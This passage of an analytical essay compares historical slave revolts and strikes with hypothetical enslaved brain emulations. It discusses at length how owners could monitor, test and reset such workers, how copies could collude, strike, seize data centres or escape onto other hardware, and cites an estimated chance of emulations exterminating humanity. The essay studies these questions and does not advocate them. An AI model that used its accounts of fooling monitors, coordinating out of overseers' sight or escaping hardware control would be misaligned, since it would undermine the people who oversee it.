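That fit depends partly on how one codes each case. Jamaica is coded as "partly" divided because of the crisis over parliamentary reform, but Virginia was divided too, between east and west. Denmark was fighting a war in Schleswig in 1848, though it isn't clear that this made any difference on St Croix, where the governor had to decide within hours. With eleven cases and three conditions, changing two or three entries would change the result.

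The cases are not independent, since people on St Croix acted after hearing about Martinique. They are also far from a fair sample. Hazareesingh mentions around a hundred uprisings in Spanish Mexico alone between 1523 and 1821. Including these, nearly all of which predate any antislavery movement, would greatly lengthen the list of revolts without abolition. The sample also omits Pennsylvania and Chile, which abolished slavery without a revolt.

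Brazil fits the combination worst. It was at peace in 1887, and its planters still had great influence in parliament. The army refused to hunt fugitives, which could count as a division among the rulers, but the refusal was partly a result of the slaves' flight. Rulers may also defend slavery without owning slaves themselves. Most of the men who governed France in 1802 owned none, but they sent an army to restore slavery in Guadeloupe.

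## Whether emulated workers could strike or withhold effort

Samuel Sharpe timed his strike for the cane harvest because Jamaican planters could not bring in the crop without the people they owned. Emulated workers might have less power, since an owner could replace them with copies of somebody else, or more, since a thousand copies of one person could all refuse together. Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, economists and colleagues, argued over much of this in 2016, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Nobody had made an emulated worker, so both reasoned from what they knew about human workers.

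### Caplan's argument

Caplan began in June with a review on the economics website Econlib. Hanson expected employers to copy only a small number of people, and Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In July Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps.

1. Most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, so the law would not protect them.
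2. Humans would choose whose brain to copy and what conditions each copy woke up in. If neither law nor conscience stopped them, they could choose slavery.
3. The only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is not knowing how much they can do, and that matters even less if the owner has picked docile people.
4. Copying removes the ignorance. The owner makes a few dozen copies, makes their survival depend on their results, and sees what they achieve. He then demands as much from every other copy, under threat of pain.
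5. Humans would stay in control, because workers selected for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

Caplan also uses the third step to explain why slaveholders ever offered rewards. In another Econlib post, he imagined an owner who threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile. That owner would have to kill nine-tenths of his slaves, including many who had done their best. If he knew what each could do, he could set individual quotas just within reach and punish only the shirkers.

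### Hanson's four arrangements

Caplan wrote his five steps in reply to *The Future of Slavery*, where Hanson had already argued that slavery takes several forms. Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which owners have combined in four ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | Where Hanson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner directs the work closely and enforces it with pain | Galleys, mines, cotton fields |
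| Mixed control | The worker decides many details, seldom suffers pain and keeps some income | Domestic service, complex jobs |
| Debt | The worker chooses a job and a home, and owes fixed payments or a share of earnings | Cities of the American South |
| Ransom | The owner sells these rights back to the worker or the worker's associates | Purchases of freedom, often on credit |

Robin Hanson expects full control to be the most profitable arrangement for only a few emulated jobs, because most of the work would be complex. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he wrote that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. He argued that the best guide to emulated workers would be the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody motivates them with torture.

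Caplan answered that those people can quit. He is right that research on workers who are free to leave can't show how workers who aren't would perform under terror. His example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and built a bomb quickly, is less convincing. They also had information from spies in the American project, and the Americans had built their bomb in about three years without threatening their scientists with death.

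John Hare, a reader of Caplan's, gave a small example on the other side in a comment on Econlib. He had employed a man on work release from prison who could not risk disagreeing with him, since even a baseless complaint could send the man back to jail. Hare found him less productive than when he later worked there as a free man. This is only one man's story, but it suggests that fear could harm complex work without any deliberate resistance, because a frightened worker doesn't point out the boss's mistakes.

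Dari-Mattiacci writes in *Slavery and Freedom* that masters in ancient Rome usually relied on physical punishment for simple tasks and rewards for tasks that needed thought and initiative. This pattern fits both economists' accounts. Caplan can attribute it to the masters' ignorance of what each slave could do, while Fenoaltea's account of careful work depends on ignorance of whether the worker took care on a particular occasion. Copying workers would reduce the first kind of ignorance much more than the second. An owner might know exactly how good an emulated programmer was and still not know whether she had left a flaw in the software on purpose.

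### Selection for docility

An owner can choose docile workers only if he can recognise them, and slaveholders often could not. Elite slaves planned the rising in Saint-Domingue, and Howick told the Commons that trusted slaves had led the one in Jamaica.

The owner of an emulation could test for loyalty more thoroughly. Shulman suggests watching how copies behave in staged situations. An owner might give a hundred copies a chance to sabotage their work and reject the emulated person if any copy took it. Copies who suspected a test would behave well whatever they felt, so the results could mislead the owner. But as long as they couldn't tell a test from a real opportunity, the same suspicion would keep them obedient when the opportunity was real.

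Hanson mainly doubts that docility would be worth much. In his review of the literature on slavery, he found that buyers in the American South paid more for people with artisan skills or a guarantee against illness and running away, but he found no data on docility. Buyers may still have cared about it, since a guarantee against running away is partly a guarantee about temperament. They also paid less for people whose owners had chosen to sell them than for those whose owners had been forced to, probably because they suspected a hidden fault, which could have been a rebellious character.

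Hanson's evidence about free workers is better. Psychologists group docility with passivity, which tends to go with agreeableness but also with neuroticism and a lack of openness, and neurotic people are generally less productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he reports that none of the dozens of articles on productivity he used for his book came close to suggesting that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs.

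Employers who select for docility might have to accept less able workers. For a rough estimate, suppose that they want the thousand ablest of eight billion people, that ability follows a bell curve even at the extremes, and that docility is unrelated to ability. The thousandth-ablest person is then about 5.2 standard deviations above the average. If employers accept only the most docile tenth of humanity, the thousandth-ablest is about 4.7 standard deviations above it. The loss of half a standard deviation is not huge, but it could matter in a market where a slightly better worker can take over a whole trade. An employer would accept it only if he expected serious trouble from people of ordinary temperament.

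Hanson argues similarly in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could be the most important quality only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, and in that case free workers would be the better choice. Caplan answers that docile slaves save their owner the cost of terrorising them. He points out that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", which does show that rebelliousness cost them something. But an owner can want obedience without needing anyone as docile as Caplan describes. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan even says that emulations would have little personality and little role in organising themselves.

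The first people emulated would probably not be willing slaves. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that because early scanning would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. But he accepts that if the law allowed it and owners managed to enslave even one productive emulation, they could use copies of it for every job they wanted slaves to do.

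Owners might also try to alter their existing workers. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in his review of Hanson's book, imagines software versions of stimulants that keep workers focused on the task, and bosses who control the reward centres of their employees' brains. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships are part of what makes people productive. A wandering mind can notice problems nobody has asked about. A boss who controlled the reward centre would still have to supervise workers to know which work deserved a reward.

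### What a trial can show about years of work

Caplan's trial would work best for a job that copies repeat in much the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that thirty copies working under threat each process between 48 and 52 insurance claims a day. If the owner demands 45 from every later copy, he will rarely punish a copy unfairly, and one that manages only 40 is probably slacking.

After three years on different kinds of claims, with different customers, the copies' output might range from 20 to 80 even if they all worked hard. A quota of 45 would now punish many hard workers, while a quota of 20 would let most of the copies coast. The owner would know nearly as little about their abilities as the slaveholder in Caplan's example. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, made the more general objection that employers would know emulations' true abilities only if tasks stayed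 fairly uniform over the long periods that fast emulations live through.

Longer trials would help, and fast emulations could finish them quickly. At 1,000 times human speed, thirty copies could each do 2.7 years of work in a day. But the owner would have to pay for about 80 years of computing, and computing is most of the cost of labour in Hanson's economy. The results might also not carry over to the real job, because workers learn about particular customers, tools and suppliers, as Hanson wrote in reply to a comment on Caplan's first review.

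Running a trial to set a quota doesn't help the owner with work that nobody has done before, such as designing a new engine, because the job is finished once one copy has designed the engine. The owner could have thirty copies compete and keep the best design, but this would cost about thirty times as much as getting one copy to do its best. Caplan's method therefore helps the owner least in the jobs where a worker has the most freedom to withhold effort.

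Copies might hold back in the trial too. Factory workers on piece rates have sometimes slowed down while a manager timed them, because a fast result would raise the target. Thirty copies would have the same reason to slow down, and since they think alike, they would probably all see it. The threat of death that Caplan describes is meant to prevent this, because if the owner deletes the slower half, each copy gains by working a little faster than the others.

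But the threat of deletion works only on copies that fear it. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. People who hold this view would be the most willing to work as temporary copies and the hardest to frighten with deletion, though the owner could still threaten them with pain.

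### Supervision at high speed

McCluskey also asked how humans would monitor such workers after the trial. If a human checks once a day, a worker running at 1,000 times human speed lives 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, between checks. McCluskey estimated three or four years, which he compared to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago, and he doubted that slavery had ever worked well under such conditions. He added that top managers might do millennia of work between checks, but even one millennium a day would require about 365,000 times human speed. At 10,000 times human speed, the gap would be 27 years.

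Slowing the workers down would not solve the whole problem. Hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, so for the price of one worker at 1,000 times human speed, an owner could run 1,000 copies at ordinary speed. Each copy would live only a day between daily checks, but there would be 1,000 copies to check. Either way, the owner would get up to 1,000 hours of work every hour, and one person watching without a break could see only a thousandth of it. Speed does increase how much a worker can do before a human can step in, since a worker at 1,000 times human speed could fit a week of sabotage into ten minutes.

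The obvious remedy is to use emulated supervisors who run as fast as the workers. Caplan compares the human owner to a chief executive who doesn't follow the details but is ultimately in control. Hanson compares the owner to the stockholders of a public company, who often have trouble controlling its managers. The power to dismiss a manager doesn't help much if the owner doesn't know anything is wrong. McCluskey expected emulated managers to sympathise with emulated workers, much as human managers do with their employees.

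Slaveholders had a similar problem with overseers, which Hanson describes in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, drawing on advice that planters in the American South wrote about managing slaves. Few overseers shared in the plantation's profits. Owners could see the size of this year's harvest more easily than the lasting harm from overwork, which tempted overseers to drive people too hard. Some owners insisted on approving every punishment, while others let overseers act as they saw fit and refused to hear complaints. An emulated supervisor could likewise abuse workers for quick results or cover up their slow work, and a human would find either hard to detect.

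In a hierarchy where each supervisor watched ten others, 111 supervisors on three levels could oversee 1,000 workers, and the human would need to check only the supervisor at the top. But that supervisor would live 2.7 years between checks, with authority over everyone else.

The supervisors would also add about 11 per cent to the hardware bill. A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery* supposes that emulations earn only 0.1 per cent more than they cost to run. Monitoring that added 0.1 per cent to running costs would then use up the owner's whole profit. Free workers need managers too, so only the extra supervision is a cost of slavery. But with margins that thin, even a slight loss of effort could make an enslaved worker unprofitable.

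Shulman's plan for keeping officials loyal would also suit supervisors. The owner would test a saved state for loyalty, run supervisors from it, and replace each one after a short time with a fresh copy of the same state. No supervisor would have time to befriend the workers or change its mind, but each would also start with no memory of them. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that relying on brief copies loses much of what workers gain by adapting to different tasks. A supervisor who started fresh every morning could catch a worker who had stopped working, but would struggle to judge whether a three-year project was late because the problem was hard or because the worker wasn't trying.

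Owners could record everything and search the recordings with software, which no planter could do. This would make open refusal and crude sabotage easy to detect, but would do little to expose deliberately poor judgement. If the software could judge complex work reliably, owners might use it to do the work instead.

### A strike by copies

Sharpe and his aides spent months preparing their strike by holding meetings and swearing people in. Emulated workers copied from one saved state might need no preparation. They would have the same temperament and, at first, the same memories, so if one decided the work was intolerable, the others would probably decide the same at about the same time. Shulman thinks copies with identical, stable motives could act together even without laws. Hanson is less sure, because people who want the same thing can still coordinate badly, and copies in different jobs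 would become less alike.

The similarity that helped copies strike together would also help the owner, because an offer or threat that made one copy give in would probably work on the others. Before answering the strikers, he could start another copy and see how it reacted to an offer or a threat. He could test twenty different offers or threats this way and use the most successful one on the strikers.

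Strikers can win at most what it would cost the owner to replace them. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argues that if emulations were free, wages in a trade would fall to nearly the lowest that any one able emulation would accept, since she could agree to as many copies as employers wanted. If anyone else went on strike, her copies would get the work. Hanson also thinks some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of their training. Such a family would be much like a trade union, and it could keep its prices up until someone else learned the job.

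Enslaved copies would be in a weaker position, because the owner would hold their saved states and decide who else to copy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 copies of an engineer stop work. Training someone else to do the job would cost $60,000, and each copy with its own customers learns $50 worth of information about them each week. The table shows the most each striker could demand before it would be cheaper for the owner to replace her.

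| Situation | Owner's cheapest alternative | Most each striker could win |
|---|---|---|
| Copies have their own customers, and the grievance is less than a week old | Go back to saved states from a week ago | $50 |
| Copies do identical work, and every saved state shares the grievance | Train one other person and make 1,000 copies | $60 |
| Copies have had their own customers for three years, and every saved state shares the grievance | The same, but losing what each copy had learned | $7,860 |
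| Every saved state shares the grievance, and nobody else can learn the job | None | The whole profit from the work |

Copies would gain little bargaining power from their numbers. If a thousand human engineers went on strike, their employer would have to train a thousand replacements, at a cost of $60 million. If a thousand copies doing identical work went on strike, the owner would have to train only one replacement and copy it, which works out to the $60 per worker in the second row. A fast emulation could finish three years of training in about a day.

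Restoring a worker from a saved state ends a strike only if the grievance arose after the state was saved. If the engineer refuses because she never agreed to be a slave, every copy of her is likely to refuse once she understands her position. If something after the save provoked her, the owner can restart her and avoid repeating the provocation. Only the owner would remember the strike, so she could not learn from it as human workers can learn from a strike they lose.

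For jobs that take a day or less, an owner could avoid most strikes by starting from a saved state that had already done the work willingly. Alexander describes an employer who gives one emulation a holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and sets to work cheerfully. This would not work for jobs that take years to learn, where strikers would also be hardest to replace.

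Emulated workers running at 1,000 times human speed could strike for what felt to them like a month, while only 43 minutes passed for humans. An owner who sold to human customers might hardly notice, but one whose competitors used equally fast workers would fall a month's work behind them.

Strikers who were expensive to replace could probably get something like Hanson's mixed control, with more say over their work and a share of the income. A few might bargain for their freedom. Slaveholders made such deals with skilled workers without giving up slavery, and there is no obvious reason the owners of emulations could not do the same.

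Higher pay could also put the strikers in danger. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines emulations that cost $10 a year in a market where wages are $100. Anyone who stole a copy and ran it in secret could keep the $90 difference. *If Uploads Come First* warns that thieves could turn one stolen copy into millions of slaves.

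## Whether emulated workers could revolt or escape when others own the hardware

A Jamaican planter who learned of a plot could send for the militia, but it might arrive too late. The owner of an emulated workforce could instantly pause every worker, question a few, delete the ones he blamed, and restart the others from a state saved before the plot began. Revolt against such an owner looks hopeless, though nobody can test this because emulated workers don't exist. Caplan expects humans to keep the control they start with.

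Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, points out that most copies would have few resources for a revolt. A temporary copy gets only the energy and computing time its task requires, so it could hardly work out how to avoid deletion. The reviewer still thinks Hanson is too confident that copies would accept deletion, and sees this as a huge potential source of conflict.

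The law might strengthen owners further. *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (Marinotti and Lubin, 2021) examines the television comedy *Upload*, in which a company runs the minds of dead people for living customers who pay the bills. These minds are not legal persons. They can't own property or make contracts, the company owns whatever they create, and they have no legal remedy if an account holder freezes, alters or deletes them. Marinotti and Lubin think existing law leans the same way. When a Shenzhen court recognised copyright in a computer program's stories in 2020, it gave the rights to Tencent, the company behind the program. An emulation without legal personhood could not even complain to a magistrate, as enslaved people in the British colonies could by the 1820s, and she would have no lawful way to rent a computer of her own.

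These arguments are convincing when one human controls a few machines and can switch them off, but less so for a whole economy, where owners may not run the machines themselves, may not act in time, and may lose too much by turning them off.

### Who runs the machines

Whoever can make the machines do what they want controls the hardware, and that need not be the legal owner. In Hanson's economy, emulations do nearly all the skilled work, which would include running the data centres, looking after the saved states and tracking where each worker is running. An owner who ordered a pause of ten thousand workers would depend on emulated technicians to carry it out.

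The owner might not be able to shut down the hardware by hand either. Hanson expects emulations to live in dense cities of computer hardware, where cooling pipes take up roughly half the space and the water may leave near boiling point. Humans could not work there, so emulations would presumably do the repairs through robot bodies. The owner could still cut off the electricity from outside if humans ran the power stations.

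The owner could also pay a small human staff to guard a master switch that stops every worker at once. But humans could not examine ten thousand fast minds without help from emulated technicians, so if the technicians refused, he could only stop all his workers or none of them. Brazilian planters were in a similar position in 1887, when they still legally owned their slaves but the army would no longer return those who ran away.

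Whether technicians would side with rebels depends on how they lived. Hanson argued in 1994 that most societies contain groups who could seize power if they acted together, but that they rarely try. Short people could kill all the tall people, for example, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart, and cites slaves and sharply segregated classes as examples of groups that have rebelled. He concludes that treating emulations as property would be especially unwise. An owner who partly followed this advice might free his technicians and pay them well while keeping everyone else enslaved. That could work for a time, although the technicians might be copies of the same people as the workers they were suppressing.

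Hanson does not take human control for granted. After a public debate, Caplan reported that Hanson put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation at 30 per cent, and Hanson replied that he had meant to say "at most" 30 per cent (Econlib, 2016). Hanson expects little profit in owning emulations and so little slavery, which means his figure does not estimate the risk of a slave revolt. But if free emulations could overpower humans, owning the hardware would not be enough to stop them.

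### Acting in time, and what it costs

Emulated workers running at 1,000 times human speed experience sixteen hours and forty minutes for every minute their human owner takes to notice trouble. If the trouble starts as he falls asleep and he wakes eight hours later, they have had about eleven months to act.

Running faster than humans would help emulated workers talk, plan and alter records quickly. It would help much less with physical tasks, because a lorry does not go faster when its driver thinks faster. Hanson notes that transport across a city would seem very slow to such workers. Rebels might have what felt like months to agree on a plan, but only minutes of ordinary time to move anything.

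The owner could use software that automatically paused the workers whenever it detected something suspicious, but false alarms would make this difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software checks each of 10,000 workers once a day and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000. The owner would get one false alarm every ten days, which he could investigate. But if the workers ran at 1,000 times human speed and the software checked them once in each day they experienced, it would make ten million checks and raise a hundred false alarms in an ordinary day. The owner would need much better software, or he would have to ignore most of the alarms.

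An owner can pause emulated workers who rebel without destroying them, an advantage no planter had. A planter who shot a rebel lost a worker for good, so he had some reason to hesitate. Because the owner can restart a paused worker an hour later, his threat to pause her is easy to believe.

Lost time could still be expensive. Reason gives Hanson's baseline as an economy that doubles at least once a month. A firm that stands still while its competitors double every thirty days shrinks relative to them by about 2 per cent after a day, 15 per cent after a week and half after a month. An owner with one troublesome department could easily bear the loss of a day. An owner who couldn't tell which workers were involved would have to stop them all and decide how long to look for the cause before restarting them. Restarting them from older saved states would get the work going sooner, but, as with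 a strike, it would bring back any grievance older than the saved state.

Controlling the hardware would protect owners much better against a plot in one workplace than against a revolt across many firms. In Hanson's economy, humans have retired to live on their investments, and emulations would presumably run the banks, the power grid and much of the food supply. Human owners could not pause all of them for long without endangering themselves. However, a revolt across many firms would be far harder for the workers to arrange.

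### Informers and matching copies

Conspiracies often fail because somebody informs. Suppose 200 people join a plot and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of informing. The chance that nobody informs is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the conspirators are instead 200 copies of one emulated mind that always decide alike, they in effect make a single decision, so the chance that nobody informs is 99 per cent.

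Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), an online exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson leaned towards the view that copies would diverge quickly enough to deserve separate treatment. He had earlier suggested that they might diverge on purpose. According to Hanson, identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart, so someone with a million copies should try even harder to be different.

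Even a little divergence between the copies can spoil the secrecy. Suppose that all the copies share part of the 1 per cent chance, because it comes from their common character, and that each copy faces the rest separately, because it comes from something that happened only to her.

| Shared chance of informing | Each copy's separate chance | Chance the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% |
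| 0.5% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 81% |
| 1% | None | 99% |

In the third row, only one copy in a thousand would inform for reasons of her own, yet the risk of exposure is about nineteen times that in the fourth row. An owner could raise this separate chance by giving copies different jobs and friends, or by promising freedom to the first one who informed.

He could also question one copy to learn about the rest. If his 200 workers were closely matched copies, he could learn nearly everything about the characters of the other 199 from one worker's answers, whereas he would learn little if the workers were unrelated. He could start a worker's saved state from the night before, question it and delete it without the worker ever knowing. Hanson expects courts to use archived copies similarly, to establish what somebody knew and intended at a given time. The owner could not learn the plan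 from a state saved before the plot began, but he might learn how the worker would respond to an invitation to join.

The number of rebels also depends on how alike the workers are. Suppose each of 10,000 workers has a 1 per cent chance of rebelling in a given year. If they decide independently, about 100 will rebel, and almost always between 70 and 130. The owner might keep enough guards for 200 rebels and treat the expense as a cost of business, as slave merchants did with their extra crew. If the workers are perfectly matched copies, there is a 99 per cent chance that none rebels and a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 do. The average is still 100, but enough guards for 200 rebels would be no use against 10,000.

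An owner who feared this could employ ten different people and run a thousand copies of each. If the groups decided independently, the chance that at least one rebelled in a given year would rise to nearly 10 per cent, but the chance that all ten did would be negligible. The owner would face more revolts, but each would be small enough for the other nine groups to help put down. The drawback is that the tenth-best person would have to do a tenth of the work, which might matter in a very competitive market.

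Identical copies would be dangerous to an owner mainly if he had misjudged them. Before relying on them, he could test one copy in a staged revolt to learn how all of them would behave. If one copy stayed loyal because it thought an unguarded escape route was another test, the others probably would too.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks competition would favour these groups because they could delete tired or badly trained members and replace them with better ones without objection. Emulations who cared more about their own survival would be less productive, and the groups could outbid them for computing time.

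Members could accept deletion for different reasons. Some might think they survive as long as a copy does. Others might value a cause more than their lives. Shulman imagines a soldier willing to die for her country who would do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on her commitments.

A government could choose one such person, test the saved state and copy it billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy. It could then regularly replace each official with a fresh copy. Shulman thinks there might be one official for every other resident. These officials could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, compares the possibilities to the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching.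 She adds that moral objections might prevent anyone from building it.

Assigning a guard to watch each worker, running at the same speed, would double the hardware bill. A government might pay that much for security, but a firm with thin profits could not.

The guards would also have to want what the owner wanted. Shulman's officials accept deletion because they share the group's aims, but an enslaved guard might not share her owner's. The owner could look for someone devoted to him, or he could have himself scanned and use his own copies as guards. They would run as fast as the workers, so months of the workers' time would no longer pass unwatched while he slept. But each copy would remember owning the firm and might question why it should work for somebody else. Present scanning methods also require the person being scanned to be dead.

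Rebels could benefit from the same willingness to die. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack destroys the enemy but retaliation kills nine-tenths of the attackers. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but for a superorganism it would be no worse than a normal day's deletions, because new copies could soon replace the dead. A rebel group that thought this way could lose 9,000 of its 10,000 members and carry on, and the threat of deletion would not frighten it.

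Deletion would still stop a revolt. The superorganism in Shulman's war recovers by building new hardware with what it has captured, but rebels who ran entirely on one owner's machines would have nothing to recover with once he had deleted them and their saved states. Their courage would help only if a copy survived somewhere he could not reach.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that anyone could keep so many minds in agreement at a reasonable cost. He points out that teams and firms share values much better than nations do. The parts of a large system adapt to their own circumstances, and finding and removing the resulting differences may be expensive. Evolution has also long been fitting human minds to loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken something else, perhaps mental agility. He thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the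 same benefits. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to how much the copy would start with, and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He accepts that copies of one trained worker would coordinate a bit better than other people.

Hanson's objection seems stronger against rebels than against guards. A guard on a short shift hardly needs to adapt, and her employer can replace her as soon as she starts to change. Rebels in different jobs would have drifted apart over years, and they would not control the saved states needed to reverse this. They also could not use Hanson's alternative if the law did not let them make contracts. A revolt by copies might therefore be most likely among workers who had recently finished the same training and had not yet had time to become different people.

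Anything that turned one of a set of identical guards against the owner would probably turn them all. In Shulman's proposal for treaty inspectors, two states that distrust each other would inspect both territories with joint teams of copies from each side, and every member could raise the alarm independently. An owner could reduce his risk by mixing his guards in the same way, but he would then rely on the loyalty of several people instead of one and would have to test each of them.

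### Leaving the owner's machines

Fugitives in the American Civil War and in Brazil became a threat to slavery when the people responsible for returning them stopped returning them. An emulation who fled would also need the people responsible for returning her not to do it, and she would need a machine to run on.

A field hand who fled a plantation took his labor with him, but an emulated worker who escaped by copying herself to another computer might leave behind a version of herself who was still at work and still enslaved. Whether that counts as escaping depends on how she thinks about copies. The survey of philosophers that Shulman cites did not ask about copies who exist side by side. She might take great risks to free the other copy if she thought of her as a sister, but might not try if she cared only about her own future.

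If an emulated worker escaped, her owner would lose much less than a São Paulo coffee planter did when slaves fled in 1888. He could start a saved copy of her the same day and lose only what she had learned since it was saved. Even if thousands of copies fled, he could keep his business running, so escape would probably not make slavery unprofitable the way it did on the plantations.

An owner of emulated engineers would have a different reason from a planter's to prevent escape. Hanson compares trained emulations to software, which is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. If one engineer escaped, she could sell the same skills or let others copy her, which would lower the price of the work done by the owner's remaining engineers. Owners might therefore guard against a single escape more carefully than planters did. According to *The Future of Slavery*, the only modern trends that favour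 slavery are easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape, and Hanson expects both to continue in an economy of emulations.

Whether emulated workers could revolt or escape would depend largely on how well people could protect their computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation will be comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights over computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. They were writing about catastrophes in general, but their distinction also applies to runaway workers. Salamon mentions that groups of copies might take over hardware by economic means or by hacking, though only emulations who could own property could use economic means.

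| | The law lets emulations own or rent machines | The law does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners can enforce their rights over computing time** | A fugitive can live safely on machines she pays for | She needs a human or a firm willing to shelter her |
| **Computing time is easy to steal** | She can find a machine easily, but so can anyone who wants to steal her | She can hide, but has no legal protection from whoever finds her |

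Strong property rights would therefore make it harder for an emulation to escape but would make her safer afterwards. She would do best if the law let her own a machine and the government kept everyone else off it. She would do worst if she were property and ran on a stolen machine that other people could steal from her.

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slower processors would also leave an escaped emulation very few places to run. Suppose that one emulation needs 10,000 data-centre chips, each drawing about 700 watts. The chips alone would use 7 megawatts, as much as thousands of homes, and whoever paid for the electricity would notice. If ordinary computers could later run an emulation, it might have millions of places to hide.

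Eckersley and Sandberg also tentatively favour developing emulation openly, with software that anyone can use, because they see some reason to think computers can be made secure. They say openness may be more dangerous if computers turn out to be deeply insecure. Open software would let more people shelter a fugitive emulation, but it would also let more people enslave her.

### Theft and the need for a refuge

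An emulation that left its owner would also lose his protection. Owners would guard their workers from thieves out of self-interest, as planters guarded their slaves. Because thieves could turn one stolen copy into millions of slaves, Hanson expected even free emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in, and they might be wary of travelling as data without strong encryption.

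Slave catchers who seized a fugitive in Kentucky in 1862 could sell him only once, but a thief who caught an escaped emulation could sell a copy of her to every buyer he found, and recovering one copy would do nothing for the others. She also could not tell from inside a new machine whether the people running it were friends, because they would control everything she saw. A worker who understood these risks might sensibly stay with an owner she hated rather than flee to a stranger's hardware.

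Hanson's answer to the problem, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, is to enforce property rights. He argues that emulations would need them even if their own copies were perfectly loyal, because copies of other people might still rob or enslave them. This works only for emulations who own themselves, because the same rights would require the police to return any who escaped from an owner.

A ban on slavery would also be hard to enforce. Gizmodo, reporting on Anders Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation, lists illegal copying, instant erasure and editing among the dangers. Hanson told Gizmodo in a separate interview that if minimum wages rose far above what the market would pay, businesspeople would evade them with hidden copies, and that stopping this might require draconian enforcement. In his exchange with Hughes, he said he could hardly imagine regulation raising an emulation's wage above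 $10 a year if the unregulated wage were $1. Abolition would face the same difficulty because owners could run slaves in secret, and a government would have to inspect private computers to stop them. Such inspections would protect fugitives in a country without slavery but expose them in a country that allowed it.

So a fugitive would need a place with spare machines, a law that treated her as a person, and a government willing to keep both her old owner and new thieves away. Hanson and Hughes discussed what such a law might contain. Hughes suggested that uploads should keep at least 30 per cent of their computing time for their own enrichment, and that the law should ban drugs or chips that made workers loyal. If emulations would otherwise work all the time, his 30 per cent rule would raise the hardware cost of an hour's work by about 43 per cent. Shulman warns that in an economy that doubled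 every few weeks, countries with costly rules could quickly fall behind those without them and might give the rules up. If Hanson is right that slavery harms motivation, a free country might be able to keep up, at least in complex work.

A poor fugitive could also cut costs by running more slowly. Hanson points out in *The Future of Slavery* that emulations who could not afford ordinary speed could stay free this way. The first emulations might save much less, because they would need as much memory at low speed as at high speed.

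The Union army took in fugitive slaves partly because it wanted their labour, and each fugitive gave it another worker. A country at odds with the owner's would likewise have a strong reason to welcome the first copy of an emulated engineer who escaped to it. But it would have hardly any economic reason to admit a second, because it could copy the first, with or without her consent, to make as many engineers as its machines could run.

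## Whether failed resistance by emulations could still win them freedom

Jamaica's rebels lost within weeks, but their owners could not keep the news from Parliament, which had the power to overrule them. A defeated revolt or strike by emulations could win them freedom only if outsiders with power over the owners heard about it and felt sympathy or fear, or if the owners themselves decided that such workers were no longer worth the trouble. No emulations exist, so both possibilities are speculative.

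Outsiders may be harder to find than in 1833, because in Hanson's economy many of the investments humans live on would be in companies that ran emulations. The average voter would have less at stake than a planter did, but would still have something to lose.

Public opinion would also change very slowly from the workers' point of view. The twenty months between the Jamaican revolt and the Act would last nearly 1,700 years for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. Saved states could make up for this delay. A government could restart and free a rebel whose owner had deleted her, if her saved state survived, whereas nobody could bring back Samuel Sharpe after 1833.

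### What outsiders would see

Jamaica's planters left plenty of evidence, including hundreds of trials, wrecked chapels and angry missionaries who sailed to Britain. An owner who reset emulations after they rebelled might leave no bodies or trial records, and the emulations might not remember rebelling.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a firm in the 2080s that builds an emulation called Emma. When she makes a choice the engineers dislike, they erase her memory of it, adjust her mind and test her again. They often trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she does. After about ten million years of her experience, which take less than two calendar years, the firm starts offering her services to customers. Bradley and Saad put many possible wrongs into one story to show how easily each could happen, and they don't present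 it as a forecast.

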